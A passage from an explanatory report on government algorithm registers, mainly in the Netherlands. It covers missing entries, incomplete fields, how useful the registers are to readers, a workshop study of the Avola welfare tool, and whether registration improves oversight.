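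The European database will cover only a small part of what the national lists contain. A French scoring grid on paper is not AI, and neither are many of the simple calculations that decide who gets a benefit. In June 2026, the 41 high-risk systems in the Dutch national register made up less than 3% of its entries. The Ministerie van Financiën reported in 2025 that the tax, customs and benefits offices had no high-risk algorithms. On that classification, the benefits office, which pays childcare benefit, would have nothing to register in the European database.

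## What the registers leave out, and who uses them

Reading a register doesn't reveal which algorithms are missing from it, so auditors, campaigners and researchers have had to compare registers with counts and documents from elsewhere. Most of this evidence comes from the Netherlands.

### Missing systems

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of the 433 AI systems that government organisations reported to it were in the national register, though not all of them had to be. *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), a summary by the Dutch transparency foundation Open State, put the share of impactful algorithms in the register at 2% after two years, based on an estimated total. The register has grown a good deal since these first counts, so neither figure describes it today.

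In May 2024, the Rotterdam Court of Auditors identified more than 60 possibly risky algorithms used by the city, some of them very advanced. That September, the city's register had 20 entries, eight high-risk and twelve low-risk, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. Even if all 20 were among the auditors' 60, about 40 had no public entry. Rotterdam's list in the national register was hardly longer in May 2026.

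One reason may be the city's procedure. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rotterdams politiek-bestuurlijk waardenkader algoritmes 2025* (2025), a paper for the city council, explains that officials register each algorithm internally but publish the entry only when all the information is complete. A risky system can therefore stay out of public view until its entry is finished.

Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, examined for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom how the ten largest Dutch municipalities apply data protection law to their algorithms. The study drew on public documents and the national register. Bits of Freedom also sent each municipality a freedom-of-information request for documents about how it uses algorithms. Dutch law allows four weeks for a reply. Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use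 in municipalities* reports that only Nijmegen met the deadline. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Groningen supplied documents late, and the group mentions none from the other six. The three municipalities with the most entries in the national register, Amsterdam, Utrecht and The Hague, all missed the deadline.

Bits of Freedom concluded that the cities' inventories were poor and that cities could not always justify using an algorithm. It found that cities often used the most complex and invasive tools on people receiving benefits, residents of "problem neighbourhoods" and teenagers. The main purpose was usually enforcement, and when cities named support as a second purpose, they rarely provided much of it. Bits of Freedom is a campaign group, and its conclusions rely heavily on documents from four cities. It also did not count the algorithms missing from the register. Still, a city that can't find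 its documents about an algorithm will struggle to write a proper entry for it. The group wants parliament to require registration of high-impact algorithms by law.

Software from outside suppliers is especially easy to miss. In 2026 the Auditdienst Rijk, the Dutch government's internal auditor, examined how ten national bodies use the register. Five had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot, as Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should write the entry. The problem probably matters more for municipalities, which often rely on suppliers' software.

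### Two lists of the same country

Researchers can also look for gaps by comparing two lists that cover the same country. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, by Dipto Das and Shion Guha, draws on 8,368 entries from national and international lists. One of the international lists, Public Sector Tech Watch, collects AI projects from public bodies across Europe, so a Dutch system could appear both there and in the national register.

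For every country with two lists, Das and Guha compared the entries' names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions. They found 490 possible matches in total and confirmed 81 by hand. They measured Jaccard overlap, which is the number of systems on both lists divided by the number of different systems on the two lists together, so identical lists would score 1. The Dutch register had 1,507 entries and Tech Watch had 168 Dutch ones, with nine matches. Together they covered 1,507 + 168 − 9 = 1,666 different systems, so the overlap was 9 ÷ 1,666, or about 0.005.

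| Country | Entries in national list | Entries in Tech Watch | Matches | Share of Tech Watch entries with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 74% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5% |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4% |

The French list appears to be the volunteers' inventory, which also has 120 systems, so that row says little about official publication.

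The Dutch overlap was bound to be low, because the national register is nine times as long and accepts simple calculations that don't belong on a list of AI projects. The last column is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the other 159 Dutch systems are missing from the register. The lists may give the same system different names, and Das and Guha rejected doubtful matches. Pilots also make up 41% of Tech Watch's entries across all countries, whereas 91% of the Dutch register's entries are systems already in use, and Dutch bodies don't have to register a system before they use it. The comparison also excluded single-city registers, such as Rotterdam's, although national lists could include local systems.

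### Blank and uninformative fields

Some information is missing because the form has no field for it. Das and Guha reduced the schemas to 23 comparable fields. Every list included the system's name and the organisation responsible, and most included a description and the type of technology. By their count, only the US schema had a field for how people can appeal, and only the Dutch and US schemas had one for risks. The count seems to understate what the UK covers, since its full template has sections on both.

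A longer form doesn't guarantee fuller entries. The US schema covered 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in only 55% of them on average and often left the appeals field empty. Argentina's entries were complete, but its schema covered only five fields. Dutch bodies filled in about 84% of their fields.

The Auditdienst Rijk checked 37 Dutch entries and found that officials almost always completed the administrative fields correctly but usually didn't follow the publication standard in the substantive ones. They listed almost only advantages under "considerations" and left the impact assessment field empty in two thirds of the entries, a worse record than Rotterdam's. The auditors judged a third of the entries impossible for outsiders to follow.

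Rekenkamer Utrecht (2025), the city's audit office, reported that all 45 algorithms the city considers impactful were in its public register, and praised this as progressive. But it found the information on matters such as risk inadequate, and wanted it to be more concrete and up to date. Utrecht also did not disclose how it decides whether an algorithm is impactful, so readers cannot check its judgement about the algorithms it considers not impactful.

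Some register entries are deliberately vague. The Dutch consumer and markets authority told NL Digital Government that it describes some algorithms only in broad terms because companies could undermine its supervision if they knew exactly how the algorithms worked. These entries still reveal that the algorithms exist, but readers can't necessarily tell from a broad description that something is missing, as they can from the UK's "EXEMPT" label.

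### Who the readers are

The Rotterdam Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. Readers may want different things from a register, and a short entry can easily satisfy none of them. A benefit recipient may want to know why the city chose their file and what they can do about it, while a campaign group or an ombudsman's researcher may want the error rate and the full impact assessment.

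*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) draws on 33 policy documents and in-depth interviews with 27 people, some from the public organisations that fill Dutch registers and others from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use them. The authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful, and public organisations were selective about what they disclosed. Authorities and watchdogs have the most time and expertise to read the registers, which suggests that other readers would not find them useful either. But the interviews predate much of the register's growth, and 27 people are too few to show how widely either finding holds.

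### Mapping a welfare tool

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how much expert readers could learn from one register entry. They chose the entry for Avola, a tool that a Dutch municipality uses to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its makers wrote based on the law, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The entry was more detailed than most, describing the datasets, the caseworker's role, the legal articles and the complaints procedure. It also stated that the municipality had assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

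The study's eight participants were four municipal officials, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them, including two of the officials, took part in three-hour mapping workshops. Each received a large printed map of Avola and the bodies around it, based mainly on the entry, and added whatever they thought was missing. The research team combined the six maps and used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how the arrangements could fail.

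One scenario began with out-of-date personal data, a possibility that an ombudsman researcher had raised. Avola could recommend a refusal based on the old data, and a caseworker who saw the tool as simply "the law" might accept the recommendation. The entry emphasised that a person decides, but a participant pointed out that it could not show that person's working conditions, such as time pressure or having to justify every departure from Avola's advice.

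In another scenario, each complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the file. If nobody collects the complaints, a fault that affects many applicants could look like a series of unrelated mistakes, and the developer would have no reason to correct it. The civil society participants could not tell from the entry how the municipality handles complaints in practice.

The entry also gave no results from the two assessments. The municipality let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which contained no evidence of violations. Its answer about Avola's errors was that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An ombudsman or campaign group could obtain the document through a freedom-of-information request and still not know how often the tool is wrong.

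These hazards are scenarios, and the researchers did not report that any had harmed an applicant. The researchers also had interviews and internal documents, so the participants' expertise explains only part of the difference between the register entry and the final map. The ombudsman's researchers added the least to the map. They cared more about what happens to a citizen than about how the system works, and one thought the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power".

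### The objection that registers list harmless systems

A year after the first registers opened, Cath and Jansen (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Dutch Comfort*, a reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised Amsterdam and Helsinki for treating AI as an ordinary public utility. The two registers' eight entries were mostly for uncontentious tasks. Welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done some of the worst damage, were absent, and Cath and Jansen thought the most sensitive systems were unlikely to be added. Amsterdam's register also covered only the city government's own systems, leaving out those used by the police and private companies in the same streets.

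Cath and Jansen feared that an algorithm register would reassure people without giving them any real control. They called this "ethics theater", comparing it to security checks that make travellers feel safer but don't protect them. A city registers an algorithm after deciding to use it, so the register can also distract from whether the city should use it at all. They nevertheless called registers "a laudable first step" and hoped the experiment would succeed.

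Their prediction about sensitive systems was too pessimistic. A municipal register lists Avola as a high-risk system. Rotterdam's national entries include the model that helped choose which benefit recipients to re-examine, and Bristol's model about young people at risk is in the UK repository. Registration extends to youth justice too. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the child protection board registered its most detailed risk assessment tool in 2023, and the police were due in 2025 to add a tool that screens for reoffending.

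But the gaps are still largest where Cath and Jansen expected them. The Dutch justice and asylum ministries had registered fewer than a third of their high-risk systems by summer 2025. Exceptions also cover criminal investigation in the Netherlands and fraud detection in France. Nieuwenhuizen found that public organisations disclose selectively, which also supports Cath and Jansen's objection.

The evidence on false reassurance is more indirect. De Troya and colleagues warn that merely stating that an assessment took place may give the public a false sense of security, and the empty answer about Avola's errors makes this worry reasonable. Their study did not measure whether residents read such statements or feel reassured by them.

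### Whether registration improves internal control

Floridi had argued that knowing that someone may be watching is enough to make governments use AI better. Cath and Jansen replied that watching the powerful is often not enough to hold them to account. Nieuwenhuizen takes a position between these two views, calling the work of filling in a register "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Nieuwenhuizen's interviews suggest that registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency, but that they could have a "disciplining effect" on the officials who fill them in, because an organisation that has to publish a list must first find its algorithms and ask what risks they carry.

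The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's task force found far more algorithms than the agency had registered. Rotterdam has started checking high-risk algorithms every six months and the others every year, under the same system of rules as its register.

But finding the algorithms doesn't ensure that anyone controls them. Utrecht had registered all 45 of its impactful algorithms when its auditors found that departments did not consistently follow the city's own guidelines. The auditors looked closely at five algorithms, spoke to staff, and came across one algorithm that worked without human intervention, although the city wants a person to make every decision. Utrecht also kept poor track of whether departments made the improvements its ethical reviews recommended, and departments often did not monitor whether their measures against risks worked.

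The Auditdienst Rijk found similar weaknesses in how eight national bodies, including the tax office, managed their algorithms. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Neither audit compared bodies before and after registration, so these bodies might have managed their algorithms even worse without it. For now, the case that registration improves internal control is stronger for making inventories of algorithms than for reducing their risks.

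### Outsiders who acted on an entry

None of these studies and audits describes a journalist, court, ombudsman or city council that used a register entry to get an algorithm changed or stopped. The documented uses are more modest. Bagchi consulted the national register for the Bits of Freedom study, and the auditors in Utrecht and at the Auditdienst Rijk examined entries to criticise them. Rotterdam's external advisory board of four academics receives the city's full register and chooses cases from it. The board can advise on them without being asked, but the council paper doesn't name an algorithm that the city changed as a result.

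The nearest case involving parliament concerns Rotterdam's benefits model. In the 2021–22 session, the government answered MPs' questions about the model by pointing to the city's register, in a reply published by the Tweede Kamer. But the concern had come from an audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021), which warned that the algorithm might produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a stand-in for another characteristic. National newspapers covered the report, and the city's executive accepted all six recommendations. According to Gemeente.nu, the city stopped using the algorithm immediately.

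Court challenges have also succeeded without a register. Before Amsterdam's opened, campaign groups won a case against a national system for detecting welfare fraud, even though the government had revealed little about how the system worked.

Utrecht's councillors are well placed to act on entries because they can question the city's executive directly. They told the auditors that they wanted more specific and more current information about algorithms, even though all 45 impactful algorithms were already in the public register. A journalist or councillor may have started from an entry without mentioning it, so some cases could be unrecorded.
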